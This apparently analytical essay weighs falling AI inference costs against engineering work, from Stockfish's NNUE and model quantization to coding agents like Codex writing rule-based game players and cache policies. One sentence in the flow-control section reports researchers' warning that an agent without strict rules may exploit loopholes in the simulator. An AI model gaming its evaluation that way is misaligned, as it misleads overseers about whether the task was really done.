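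The price of running a model at a given level of quality has fallen very unevenly. On GPQA Diamond, the price of reaching the highest range of scores fell 31-fold a year, while that of reaching the lowest fell only 1.7-fold. Over the same period, the cost of running the best model at the time rose 3- to 18-fold a year, because the newest models are larger and reason for longer before they answer. Engineering that cuts running costs by a fixed percentage therefore pays off sooner on the newest models, while at older levels of quality it takes more and more queries to pay off.

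Cheaper computing explains only a small part of the fall in the price of running a model. Competition should keep the price of open-weight models close to the cost of the chips. The price of a given score from these models fell about 4.6-fold a year, and better hardware accounts for a factor of 1.43, or 23 percent of the fall on a logarithmic scale. Gundlach and colleagues attribute the remaining factor of about 3 to better algorithms, including smaller models trained to do the work of larger ones. But the estimate depends on looking only at models with the best price for their score. Among all open models on GPQA Diamond, the price fell just 1.2-fold a year, and the interval around that figure includes no fall.

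More recent data suggest a faster decline. Roodman (2026), in *The plunging price of thought*, found that the cost of a given score on five benchmarks had fallen 47 percent a quarter since 2023, or 13-fold a year. Tabarrok (2026), in *The Price of Intelligence is Falling Rapidly*, repeats Roodman's main example. OpenAI's o3 model cost about $0.30 a question to score 75 percent on GPQA Diamond, and in mid-2026 its GPT-5.6 Luna matched that score for $0.0004. The example is not typical, because the cost fell much faster than 13-fold a year. Its dates are also doubtful. Roodman and Bye (2026), in *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology*, say that OpenAI released o3 on 31 January 2025, but OpenAI released the smaller o3-mini that day and o3 in April.

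In the same example, cheaper inference weakens the case for engineering. If $500,000 of work cuts the cost of a question by a quarter, it saves 7.5 cents a question at o3's price and breaks even after 6.7 million questions. At Luna's price, it saves $0.0001 a question and breaks even only after 5 billion.

The decline in cost may be slowing. According to *Yapay zekada benzeri görülmemiş ucuzlama rallisi*, an account of the Epoch report in the Turkish newspaper Yeniçağ, the cost of a given score falls 66 percent a quarter at first and 32 percent a quarter after two years, or about 75-fold a year at first and less than 5-fold later. Epoch AI's *How persistent is the inference cost burden?* (2026) suggests why the decline might slow further. Below some number of parameters, a model is probably too small to be generally capable, and small models trained to imitate larger ones tend to do better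 on benchmarks than in ordinary use.

By contrast, *Tiered Super-Moore's Law* (2026) reports that the median list price of a million tokens fell from about $30 in early 2023 to under $0.50 in early 2026, without adjusting for quality. Zhu (2026), in *The Price of Intelligence*, adjusted for quality by estimating each model's capability from public test scores. He found that the price per token at constant quality fell about 40 percent a year from January 2025 to July 2026, but did not fall in the last seven months of that period. Chip rents were rising in those months, which may be part of the reason.

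| Measurement | Period | Fall per year | Queries a year needed to recover $500,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI, price of chip performance | 2023–2025 | 1.5-fold | 2.0 billion |
| Zhu, token price at equal quality | 2025–2026 | 1.7-fold | 2.6 billion |
| *Tiered Super-Moore's Law*, median token price | 2023–2026 | 3.9-fold | 6.8 billion |
| Gundlach and colleagues, cost of a given score | 2024–2025 | 5- to 10-fold | 8.0 to 11.5 billion |
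| Roodman, cost of a given score | 2023–2026 | 13-fold | 12.8 billion |

The last column applies the formula gE/s to the example, with the number of queries held constant.

Much of the disagreement comes from what each study measures. Zhu measures the price of tokens and gives every listed model equal weight, while Roodman measures the lowest cost of finishing a task. A newer model may cost more per token and still answer a question for less. In a comparison by Epoch AI, reaching about 27 percent on a hard mathematics benchmark took 43 million output tokens with one model in April 2025 and 5 million with another that December. The cost fell only about threefold because the newer model's tokens were more expensive. When Zhu weighted 56 models by customer use in 2025, the price fell about 95 percent in a year, compared with 86 percent unweighted. He also withdrew an earlier finding about the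 price per completed task because his token counts came from a single measurement in the summer of 2026.

### Knowledge of the chip and knowledge of the task

Engineers who make a model cheap to run often use knowledge of the hardware, as DeepSeek's did in training. Sutton's argument doesn't cover this kind of knowledge, which is useful across tasks but loses its value on a different chip. Knowing how a chip's memory works, for example, helps with both chess and translation. Only knowledge specific to a task, such as knowledge of chess, counts against the bitter lesson.

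A shortcut that produces exactly the same answer with less calculation can't limit later progress the way a wrong assumption can.

### Stockfish's network

Stockfish evaluates millions of positions for each move, so even a little extra computing time per position makes its search much shallower. In August 2020 its developers added a small neural network of a type called NNUE, for "efficiently updatable neural network", which programmers had first used for shogi, a Japanese relative of chess. The network had to run on ordinary processors, without a graphics chip.

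Each input to the first version was a yes-or-no fact about the position of one side's king and one other piece. There were 41,024 possible facts for each side, but at most 30 could be true at a time, because a chessboard holds at most 30 pieces besides the kings. Each true fact added its own list of 256 numbers to a running total. Calculating the totals for both sides from scratch would take up to 30 × 256 × 2 = 15,360 additions. But an ordinary move changes the position of only one piece, so the program can subtract one list and add another for each side, which takes 1,024 operations in total. It has to recalculate a side's total from scratch only when that side's king moves.

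The remaining layers were small and took about 17,400 multiplications. The developers stored their numbers in 8 bits, so a processor that multiplies 32 such numbers at once needed about 550 steps. They used their knowledge of the chip in choosing 8-bit numbers. The running total relies on a fact about the task, that a move changes very little of the board, but it uses whole numbers and gives exactly the same result as a full calculation. This method restricts the design because it works only for the first layer.

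Stockfish's developers kept their hand-written evaluation, a formula built from chess concepts such as king safety, for positions where one side was far ahead in material. *Stockfish NNUE* reports that this made the program up to 10 percent faster. The need for speed should encourage engineers to keep a method like this one, which was less accurate than its replacement but faster, and was precise enough for lopsided positions.

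It lasted three years. By then the hand-written evaluation was about 250 Elo points weaker than the network, according to the developers' documentation quoted in *SF wiki exploration*. A program 250 points weaker than its opponent scores about 19 percent of the available points. *Stockfish 2023071120 NNUE for Windows and Linux* (2023) dates the evaluation's removal to 11 July 2023 and lists a change of −2.35 Elo, so the program played very slightly worse without it. Next Chess Move's *Remove classical evaluation* records that the developers accepted the slightly weaker play because the formula made up about a quarter of the code and they no longer wanted to maintain it. They had also hoped that it would suggest new inputs for the network, but it never did.

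The break-even calculation leaves out the time programmers continually spend on maintenance. In February 2024 the developers replaced the old formula with a second network, much smaller than the main one. A fast evaluation for easy positions was still useful, but by then a learned one could provide it.

### Smaller numbers, smaller models, faster kernels

Companies that serve language models do similar work on a larger scale. One method is quantization, which stores a model's parameters with fewer bits. A model with 70 billion parameters takes up 140 gigabytes at 16 bits per parameter, too much for one H100, which has 80 gigabytes of memory. At 4 bits the parameters take up 35 gigabytes and fit on one chip with room for the conversation's data. Engineers limit the rounding errors by scaling the parameters in small groups, as DeepSeek did with its 8-bit numbers.

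Running a copy of the model on one chip instead of two saves $2.35 an hour at the rent SemiAnalysis reported for March 2026, or about $20,600 a year. Engineering that costs $500,000 would pay for itself within a year with 25 copies running. The main risk is making the model slightly worse, which matters more to some customers than others.

Distillation means training a small model on the answers of a large one. The developer pays for the large model's answers once, during training, and then pays only to run the small model. The best open models that can run on a consumer graphics card trail the best models overall by a year or less, according to Epoch AI's *Top 10 Data Insights and Gradient Updates of 2025*. Distillation is a general method that requires no knowledge of the subject, since the small model learns from examples like any other.

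Engineers also write kernels, the short programs that carry out one operation on a chip, and rewrite them for each new chip. To multiply matrices efficiently, they need to know how much data fits in the chip's fast memory, in what order to load it and how to keep thousands of small processors busy. A good kernel produces the same answer as a naive one, apart from tiny rounding differences, and it works whether the model is writing poetry or code.

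Other methods reduce the time chips spend waiting for memory. In speculative decoding, a small model drafts the next few tokens and the large model checks them all while reading its parameters once, rather than once per token. Suppose the small model drafts four tokens and the large model accepts each with a probability of 80 percent, stopping at the first it rejects. The large model then adds one token of its own, so each reading yields (1 − 0.8⁵)/(1 − 0.8) ≈ 3.4 tokens on average instead of one. With the right rule for accepting tokens, the text has the same statistical distribution as if the large model had written it alone.

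Large companies spend enough on compute to justify a great deal of careful engineering. Anthropic spends close to $40 billion a year on compute and infrastructure, according to Epoch AI's *Our latest work*. If half of that went to inference, a share chosen for illustration, making inference 1 percent cheaper would save $200 million a year, enough to pay for 400 projects at $500,000 each. Kennedy's argument about cost shares predicts this kind of work, since inventors work on the input that takes most of the budget. Falling prices haven't reduced the incentive, because spending on compute has grown faster than prices have fallen.

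None of this engineering puts knowledge of language into the model, and a company can reuse most of it to serve a different kind of model.

### Phones, cars and robots

A company can rent more chips when a service gets busy, but the owner of a phone can't buy more battery for one feature. Devices have limits that money lifts slowly or not at all:

- **Latency.** A car moving at 30 meters a second travels 3 meters during a delay of a tenth of a second, so it can't wait for a distant data center to decide whether to brake.
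- **Memory.** A phone shares its memory among all its programs and can't hold a model of hundreds of gigabytes.
- **Battery.** If a phone's battery holds 15 watt-hours, a processor that draws 1 watt all day empties it in 15 hours. A processor that draws a hundredth of a watt uses less than 2 percent of it in a day.
- **Heat.** A phone has no fan, so it slows its processor down when it gets too hot, however much energy is left.

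Because of these limits, a device needs each calculation to take less energy and time, and cheaper chips don't help if they draw the same power.

In 2017, Apple's engineers described how an iPhone listens for the phrase "Hey Siri". A small, low-power processor runs a network with five layers of 32 units all day. If that network finds a likely match, it wakes the main processor, which checks the same sound with a network of 192 units per layer. The larger network has 36 times as many connections between its layers but runs only for a moment, so the phone uses little energy overall. The engineers based this arrangement on what they knew about the phone's power supply, and it would suit any rare event that a device has to watch for.

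The detector also contains some knowledge of speech. The network estimates which speech sound is being spoken, and a hand-written procedure checks that the sounds of the phrase arrive in the right order. For each sound, the procedure keeps the best score so far, reached either by staying on that sound or by moving on from the one before. This is the structure of the hidden Markov models that Sutton praised for beating hand-built speech systems in the 1970s, so the procedure is hard to use as evidence against his argument.

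Cameras on small devices often rely on convolution, which saves a great deal of calculation on photographs by assuming that nearby pixels are related. *Smaller, Faster, Cheaper* points out that this assumption fails on a QR code, where a pixel gives little information about its neighbors, and a more flexible design works better there. A developer with a fixed power budget has to decide whether the device will ever have to process such images.

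In an electric car, the computer and the motor draw on the same battery. A car that uses 15 kilowatt-hours per 100 kilometers draws 7,500 watts on average at 50 kilometers an hour, so computers that draw the 2,500 watts Brooks cited would cut its range by a quarter. Tesla designed its own chip around the arithmetic its neural networks use, and in 2019 it reported that its driving computer drew about 72 watts. The comparison is loose, since Tesla's system needed a driver ready to take over. Still, it suggests that the quickest way to save power is often to keep the driving learned and design the chip to suit it.

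Robots keep more of the older engineering. In many walking robots, a learned network chooses a target angle for each joint about 50 times a second. A hand-written rule then turns the target into a motor force hundreds of times a second or more:

force = k₁ × (target angle − actual angle) − k₂ × speed of the joint

The rule makes the joint behave like a spring with a brake. It takes two multiplications and two subtractions, which the tiny chip inside a motor can do in time. A network with 200,000 parameters needs about 400,000 operations for each decision, or 400 million a second if it runs a thousand times a second. A robot's main computer could manage that, but the motor's chip generally could not. So people still write the fast part of the controller by hand, even though a learned network now handles the hard part of walking.

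### Chess knowledge that survived

Stockfish no longer uses a hand-written evaluation, but its search still contains rules that people wrote from knowledge of chess. The best known is the null-move rule, which assumes that having the turn is an advantage, as it nearly always is. Before searching a position fully, the program simulates passing its turn, which the rules of chess forbid, and runs a shallower search of the opponent's replies. If its position still looks too good for the opponent to have allowed it, the program skips the full search. The assumption fails in zugzwang, where every legal move makes a player's position worse. Zugzwang happens mostly in endgames, so the developers turn the rule off when the player to move has only a king and pawns.

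This rule counts as knowledge of chess by the test of changing the task, and it can change the answer. It survives because the program examines so many positions that a quick way to skip some of them immediately saves more computation than it uses. But cheaper computing has made it less valuable. A shortcut that halves the number of positions is worth as much as doubling the thinking time. In Hippke's experiment, Stockfish 8 lost only about a tenth as many Elo points from halving the search at millions of positions a move as at thousands. If that applies here, faster machines have removed roughly nine tenths of the rule's value. But the rule is only a few lines of code, so it takes almost no work to maintain, unlike the old evaluation.

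The developers also kept a rule for draws. A player can claim a draw after 50 moves by each side without a capture or a pawn move, so an advantage is worth less as that limit approaches. *Stockfish NNUE* describes how the program shrinks its evaluation toward zero as the count of these moves rises. The network's input gives the positions of the pieces but not this count. The developers could add the count as an input and let the network learn its effect, but one multiplication is enough, and more data wouldn't change the draw rule.

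Leela's network learns which moves are worth examining, which makes it a general alternative to the null-move rule. But Leela has to run a much larger network for every position, so it examines far fewer positions a second and needs a graphics chip to play at its best. On a phone's ordinary processor, deciding what to ignore still takes less computation with the handwritten rule.

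## Will cheap AI programmers bring back hand-built systems?

Stockfish's developers deleted their handwritten evaluation partly because they no longer wanted to maintain it. Coding agents, language models that write, run and correct programs, could make that kind of work much cheaper. In the crossover formula, the general method eventually wins because the price of computing falls while wL, the cost of the engineering work, does not. If AI does the work, wL could fall too, perhaps faster than the price of computing. If it did fall faster, the trend in relative prices that favored general methods for decades would reverse, and hand-built systems might return.

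This argument works only if AI programmers can write programs good enough to replace learned models, and if those programs are still cheap after including the cost of maintenance.

### Programs without neural networks

Jiayi Weng maintains EnvPool, software that runs games and simulations for reinforcement learning, in his spare time. He wanted to test automatically that each game still worked, which required a player good enough to get far into the game. Running a neural network for every test took too much computing, so he asked Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, to write players made only of rules. In a May blog post, *Learning Beyond Gradients*, Weng (2026) reports that some of these players matched common results from deep reinforcement learning.

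Weng concluded that many handwritten rules had failed because "they were simply too expensive to maintain". A programmer adds a rule to fix one case and breaks another, and after enough patches nobody dares to delete anything. An agent can reread the logs and rerun every old test after each edit. Weng calls this process heuristic learning. It resembles reinforcement learning, except that the agent edits code instead of adjusting a network's parameters.

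The post gives Weng's personal views, not those of any company. Codex, running the model GPT-5.4, wrote the experiment reports in the appendix. Weng published the programs and logs, so others can check the final scores, but how Codex reached them is harder to check.

### From 387 to 864 in Breakout

In Breakout, the player moves a paddle along the bottom of the screen to bounce a ball into rows of bricks, and the maximum score is 864. When Weng only asked for a strategy that solved the game, the result was mediocre. He then asked Codex to keep working through a routine: test what each action does, locate the ball and paddle, write a player, log full games, watch recordings of failures, edit the code, simplify it and check that the score hasn't dropped.

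Codex found the ball and paddle by color in the screen images, then compared their positions with the game's 128 bytes of memory to find which bytes stored them. The program uses those positions to predict where the ball will land. If the ball is 60 pixels above the paddle, falling 3 pixels a step and moving 2 to the right, it reaches the paddle's height in 20 steps, 40 pixels farther right. If a side wall is in the way, the program reflects the path. The first version scored 99, and a revision reached 387.

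At that point the player kept returning the ball, but the ball was stuck in a loop that hit no new bricks. Codex found the loop in the recording and added a rule that, after 1,024 steps without a point, shifts the paddle's aim by up to 12 pixels to knock the ball onto a new path. The score rose to 507. The paddle also moved too far ahead of fast, low balls, so Codex made it aim three steps ahead of them instead of six, which raised the score to 839.

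The last 25 points took the most trial and error, and many changes did nothing. The deliberate shift was pulling the paddle out of position for the last few bricks. Codex reduced the shift as the ball approached and corrected for a two-pixel drift caused by the delay between a command and the paddle's movement. The program then scored 864 in each of three games.

Codex later replaced the memory readings with image detection, and this version scored 864 after 14,504 steps of play. Weng warns that this doesn't mean Codex learned the game from images in 14,504 steps, because it had already worked out the strategy using the memory readings. Nearly every fix relies on a fact about Breakout that would be useless in most other games, so the finished player is an engineered method by the test of changing the task.

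### Simulated runners and 342 Atari runs

HalfCheetah is a simulated two-legged runner that earns points mainly for speed. Codex's program for it averaged 11,836.7 over five runs, which Weng places in the range of common deep reinforcement learning results. The program combines a rhythmic gait with planning. Weng explains this method most fully for Ant, a similar task with a four-legged robot. The gait alone scored 2,291 on Ant, and tuning raised that to 3,162. Codex then added model predictive control, which raised the score to about 6,000. Before each movement, the program tries dozens of small changes to the next few movements in a local copy of the simulator, keeps the best plan, carries out its first movement and plans again.

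So nearly half of Ant's final score came from search, one of Sutton's two general methods. One version tried 48 eight-step plans, or 384 simulated steps, for every real step, and the log includes only the real ones. The planner also had an exact model of the body it was controlling, while a robot outside a simulator has only an approximate one. The HalfCheetah score is therefore weaker evidence for rules than it appears when compared with networks that act without planning.

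Weng then gave Codex the same instructions for all 57 games in a standard Atari set. Codex made three attempts at each game using screen images and three using the game's memory, for 342 runs without human help. Weng scored each game on a scale where 0 is random play and 1 is a human player's score, and compared Codex's median with that of PPO, a widely used reinforcement-learning algorithm from 2017. After about a million steps, Codex's median was 0.32 with images and 0.26 with memory, well ahead of PPO. After 9.7 million steps, Codex's medians were 0.81 and 0.59, while two versions of PPO had reached 0.88 and 0.92 by 10 million.

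The programs therefore improved faster at first and were then overtaken, much as Sutton would expect. Weng also gives a median of 1.18, but that figure uses the best of six runs for each game, which makes Codex look better. His comparison counts steps of play and leaves out the compute Codex used to read logs and write code. The games also ran without the random repetition of actions that researchers often add to keep a program from memorizing a route.

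### What the programs could not do

In Montezuma's Revenge, a player has to make a long series of exact moves before earning any points. One of Codex's programs scored 400 by playing back 86 prepared moves, barely reacting to the screen. Weng treats this as a limit of ordinary rules and thinks such games need programs that can return to saved positions, search from them and store the results.

Perception is a more general limit. Codex wrote a program that plays the first-person shooter Doom by recognizing enemies and supplies from their color and brightness, which works because the graphics are simple. But Weng says he can't imagine an agent solving ImageNet, the picture-labeling test, with pure Python code and no neural network. He proposes using small networks for perception, code for rules and safety limits, and a language model to maintain the code.

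*Weight-Space Programming Doesn't Need Transformers* (2026) supports his doubt, though it tests something slightly different. Claude Opus 5.5 wrote the parameters of image classifiers directly, without training them, and they labeled 21 to 28 percent of pictures correctly on a ten-category test where guessing gets 10 percent. When a pretrained vision network converted the pictures into a small vocabulary of codes, ordinary training on those codes reached 95.8 percent with only 100 labels.

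Cheap labor doesn't help much in bringing back hand-built systems. Vision researchers spent decades trying to write down what objects look like, and the obstacle was that nobody knew how to express it in code, not the cost of programmers. Sutton's point that minds are too complex to describe simply applies to AI programmers as much as to human ones.

### Tests by other researchers

A year before Weng's post, Kuang, Rong and colleagues had a language model repeatedly revise Python programs that played three Atari games (*Learning Game-Playing Agents with Generative Code Optimization*, 2025).

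| Game | Revised program | DQN, an older learning method | PPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pong | 21 in 43 minutes | 20 in 10 hours | 19 in 2.4 hours |
| Breakout | 353 in 1.5 hours | 302 in 27 hours | 443 in 3.1 hours |
| Space Invaders | 1,200 in 36 minutes | 1,383 in 27 hours | 939 in 5.7 hours |

The time savings are less impressive than they look. The programs received the coordinates of every object instead of pixels. The researchers wrote the starting code, including a component for tunneling through the bricks in Breakout, and prepared hints for different levels of performance. They acknowledge that a well-optimized learner running 32 games at once reaches a Breakout score of about 450 in 33 minutes.

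*Heuristic Learning for Active Flow Control Using Coding Agents* (Garnier, Viquerat and Hachem, 2026) makes a fairer comparison on 13 fluid-control problems, such as using jets to reduce the drag on a cylinder. The agents could use only as many simulation steps as the reinforcement-learning methods had. They were also not allowed to copy the simulator and look ahead, an advantage Codex's planners had in Ant. The best program beat the best learned controller on eight problems, matched it on two and lost on three.

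The programs are short enough to read. One stabilizes a thin film of liquid flowing down a surface. It measures the shape of a wave upstream and waits 11 steps before acting, roughly the time the wave takes to arrive. More information didn't always help. On the cylinder, the agent's best program scored −0.12 with the usual sensors and −0.33 with measurements from the whole flow, while a learned controller scored about zero. The team thinks the extra measurements enlarged the search without making it easier. The researchers also warn that an agent without strict rules may exploit loopholes in the simulator. OpenAI supported the experiments.

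The results also depend heavily on the agent. In *EvoPolicyGym*, Wang, Song and colleagues (2026) gave four agents 128 practice episodes on each of 16 tasks and scored their final programs on hidden tests. On a two-legged walking task, GPT-5.5's program scored 249. The other three scored between −16 and −97, and random movement scored −101.

People still write better programs for many games. *Can AI Agents Learn Their Way to the Top?* (Yang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) tested seven AI agents on 12 games from an annual programming contest at Tsinghua University, using 1,920 archived programs from past contests. Claude Opus 5.5 reached first place in six games, and no agent did so in the other six. The researchers also tripled the practice-match budget of another agent, GLM-5.3, in four games where it had done poorly. Its best program improved in two of them and stayed the same in the other two.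 This resembles the leveling off that Sutton describes, although a newer model might get past it.

Yang and colleagues found that agents did worse in games with longer rules. Agents topped five of the six games with the shortest rules and only one of the six with the longest. But the length of the rules is a poor guide to whether a handwritten program can play well. Go has shorter rules than any of the 12 games, yet handwritten programs played it poorly for decades.

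### Rules for caches and data centers

Computer systems are a better fit, because they need fast decisions from a few numbers. A web cache, for example, keeps copies of recently requested files and has to decide which to delete when it is full. Engineers have written dozens of rules for this, but none is best for every pattern of requests. Neural networks can do better, but they are slow to run and hard to inspect and make safe.

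*Man-Made Heuristics Are Dead. Long Live Code Generators!* (Dwivedula, Saxena and colleagues, 2025) describes PolicySmith, a system that searches for a rule suited to one pattern of requests. A person writes a template, which defines what the rule may use, and an evaluator. A language model then writes 25 candidate rules, and the evaluator scores each by running it on a recording of real requests. The model is given the best two so far and writes 25 more, for 20 rounds, or 500 candidates in all. One winning rule starts by giving each file 20 points for every request it has received, then subtracts points for its age and size.

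PolicySmith produced eight rules this way. Each matched or beat all 14 established rules on the recording used to choose it, but that comparison favors PolicySmith because the search had optimized for that recording. On other recordings from the same collection, the rules beat every established one between 14 and 64 percent of the time. Averaged over a whole collection, the best PolicySmith rule came second to a human-designed rule published in 1998. When the best rule was chosen for each recording, adding the PolicySmith rules to the established ones improved the miss rate by only 2 percent.

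The researchers also tried rules for controlling network traffic inside the Linux kernel, where an error can crash the machine. A safety checker accepted 63 percent of the candidate rules on the first attempt and another 19 percent after the model received the error messages. *Vulcan* (2025) uses a restricted programming language that makes such errors impossible, and reports savings of up to 4.9 times in scheduling cheap cloud machines.

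PolicySmith follows AlphaEvolve, a Google DeepMind system that also improves programs by repeatedly proposing and testing changes. DeepMind reported in 2025 that AlphaEvolve had found a short formula for assigning jobs to machines, which recovered an average of 0.7 percent of the computing capacity in Google's data centers. DeepMind preferred the formula to a network trained by reinforcement learning because it performed better and was easier to understand and debug. A company with plenty of chips thus chose an engineered method over a learned one, as the argument about cheap programmers predicts.

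A program can also replace the language model that wrote it. In *AutoHarness* (2026), Lou, Lázaro-Gredilla and colleagues had Gemini 2.5 Flash, a small Google model, write complete programs to play 16 one-player text games. The programs earned an average reward of 0.870, against 0.844 for GPT-5.2 with extended reasoning, though GPT-5.2 did better in five games and the programs in only three. Testing GPT-5.2 with and without extended reasoning cost about $640, while running the programs cost almost nothing. The team did not try this with two-player games, where a program has to anticipate an opponent.

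### What an AI programmer costs

In the fluid experiments, Codex cost an average of $11.90 per problem, about the same as seven minutes of an engineer's time at $100 an hour. If the same controller took the engineer a week, Codex would cost 0.3 percent as much. That ratio is only an illustration, because Garnier and colleagues didn't time a person. The eight PolicySmith searches cost about $7 in total with a small, cheap model.

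These figures exclude the work of the people who built the simulators, wrote the evaluators and decided what counted as cheating. Dwivedula and colleagues expect people to keep specifying goals and constraints even when the search is automatic. Making rules ten times cheaper to write could therefore leave most of a project's cost unchanged if most of the work was deciding what the rules should achieve.

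Almost all of an agent's bill is for computing. For the liquid-film problem, Codex read 244,000 tokens of new input, reread 21 million stored tokens and wrote 74,000, which cost $13.95. *ARCHER* (2026), a paper on agents that turn written regulations into programs, lists GPT-5.5 at $5 per million input tokens and $30 per million output tokens. At those prices, the new input and output cost $3.44, so three quarters of the bill was for rereading.

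The price of AI engineering can therefore rise overnight, by far more than a human engineer's pay would. If DeepSeek's V4-Pro had done the job with the same number of tokens, the work would have cost 1.7 yuan before the company's price increase of August 2026 and 10.5 yuan at peak hours afterward. Both sums are tiny, but the second is about six times the first.

The evidence on maintenance is thinner. Willison (2026), a programmer who writes about AI tools, gives anecdotes about small programs. He keeps hearing from people who used agents to automate devices in their homes. Many of these devices have undocumented interfaces that may change at any time, so automating them used to risk endless repairs. He thinks people mind that risk less now because they can throw the code away and start again.

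Agents can also create maintenance problems. Weng warns that a program that only accumulates rules will eventually become too tangled even for an agent, so the agent has to keep merging patches into simpler code. In one of the Tsinghua games, GLM-5.3's program climbed from 41st place to third, but two of the model's later ideas dropped it to 46th and 43rd. The model recovered by restoring the earlier version. This was easy because the contest scored every version, whereas most business software has no such score.

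### Is the programmer a general method?

The model behind Codex is a general method, trained with an enormous amount of compute, and it can write Atari players, cache rules and fluid controllers. PolicySmith searches, in Sutton's sense, through 500 candidates. Better AI programmers also find better programs. On seven of the fluid problems, for example, Codex's average score was more than twice that of an agent running Google's Gemini 3 Pro. On this reading, the bitter lesson still holds, but the search is now for programs instead of moves.

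But much of what these agents contribute is human knowledge. Codex built Ant's gait from oscillators and feedback rules that control engineers had used for decades. Dwivedula and colleagues think that language models are good at this because they recombine known techniques, and that finding new principles may still require people. The models learned those techniques from text that people wrote, so Sutton's doubts about how to classify language models also apply to the programs they write.

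Agents also discover some things. Kuang and colleagues withheld the position of the right wall in their games, and the model worked it out from the ball's recorded path. Sutton's contrast between expertise and learning from experience is therefore hard to apply here. Agents use expertise to propose changes and experience to choose among them, and no one has measured how much each contributes.

Sutton and Chung both noted that human researchers are reluctant to drop built-in knowledge. AI agents don't have careers that depend on last year's rules, and a company can have a newer model rewrite those rules for a few dollars.

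### When compute pays for both

None of these researchers works out what AI programmers do to the crossover date, so what follows is an inference from the formula. Let A be the compute an AI programmer uses to build the engineered system, and H the cost of the human work that remains. After t years, the engineered system costs H + p₀A·e^(−gt), and the general method costs p₀C·e^(−gt). The two are equal when

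t* = ln(p₀(C − A) / H) / g

In the earlier example, the general method costs $200 million today, and price-performance grows 49 percent a year. The table applies when A is small enough to ignore.

| Human work left in the engineered system | Years until the general method is cheaper |
|---|---|
| $2 million | 11.5 |
| $200,000 | 17.3 |
| $20,000 | 23.1 |
| None | never |

If no human work remains, a change in the price of compute changes the cost of both methods by the same proportion, whether chips get cheaper or a shortage like the one in 2026 makes them more expensive. The drift in relative prices that has favored general methods ends, so σ, which measures how developers respond to such a drift, no longer affects the choice. The choice depends on which method takes less compute to build, which is cheaper to run, and whether code can do the task well enough.

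Better algorithms could still make AI engineering cheaper relative to raw compute, because the price of running a model at a given quality has fallen much faster than the price of chips. But the algorithms for training general methods also improve, and hard engineering may need the newest models, which have become more expensive to run. It is therefore unclear whether AI engineering will become cheaper or more expensive relative to compute. As long as human work remains a large part of the cost of engineering, it will preserve some of the old trend toward relatively cheaper compute.

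The compute used to train the AI programmer also belongs in A, but developers can spread it over many jobs. If a training run of 10^26 FLOP served a billion jobs, each job's share would be 10^17 FLOP, which an H100 at full speed performs in less than two minutes. An AI programmer can therefore serve many tasks, as a large model does, while writing a small program for each one.

Lower running costs would then make code the better choice wherever it works. In the earlier break-even example, $500,000 of engineering needed 5 billion queries to pay for itself. If an agent did the same work for $12, it would pay for itself after 120,000 queries. A service with 100,000 queries a day would recover the cost in just over a day instead of 137 years. Few $500,000 projects will fall to $12, but even a hundredfold reduction would make special-purpose programs worthwhile for many smaller services.

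Cheap AI labor also makes learned systems cheaper to build, because the same agents can write training software, prepare data and design small networks. Weng and Garnier and colleagues both prohibited neural networks, so their experiments show that code can compete on some tasks, but not that an agent would choose it over a neural network. A more direct test would let the agent build either kind of system and would count all the compute used, including what the finished system needs to run.
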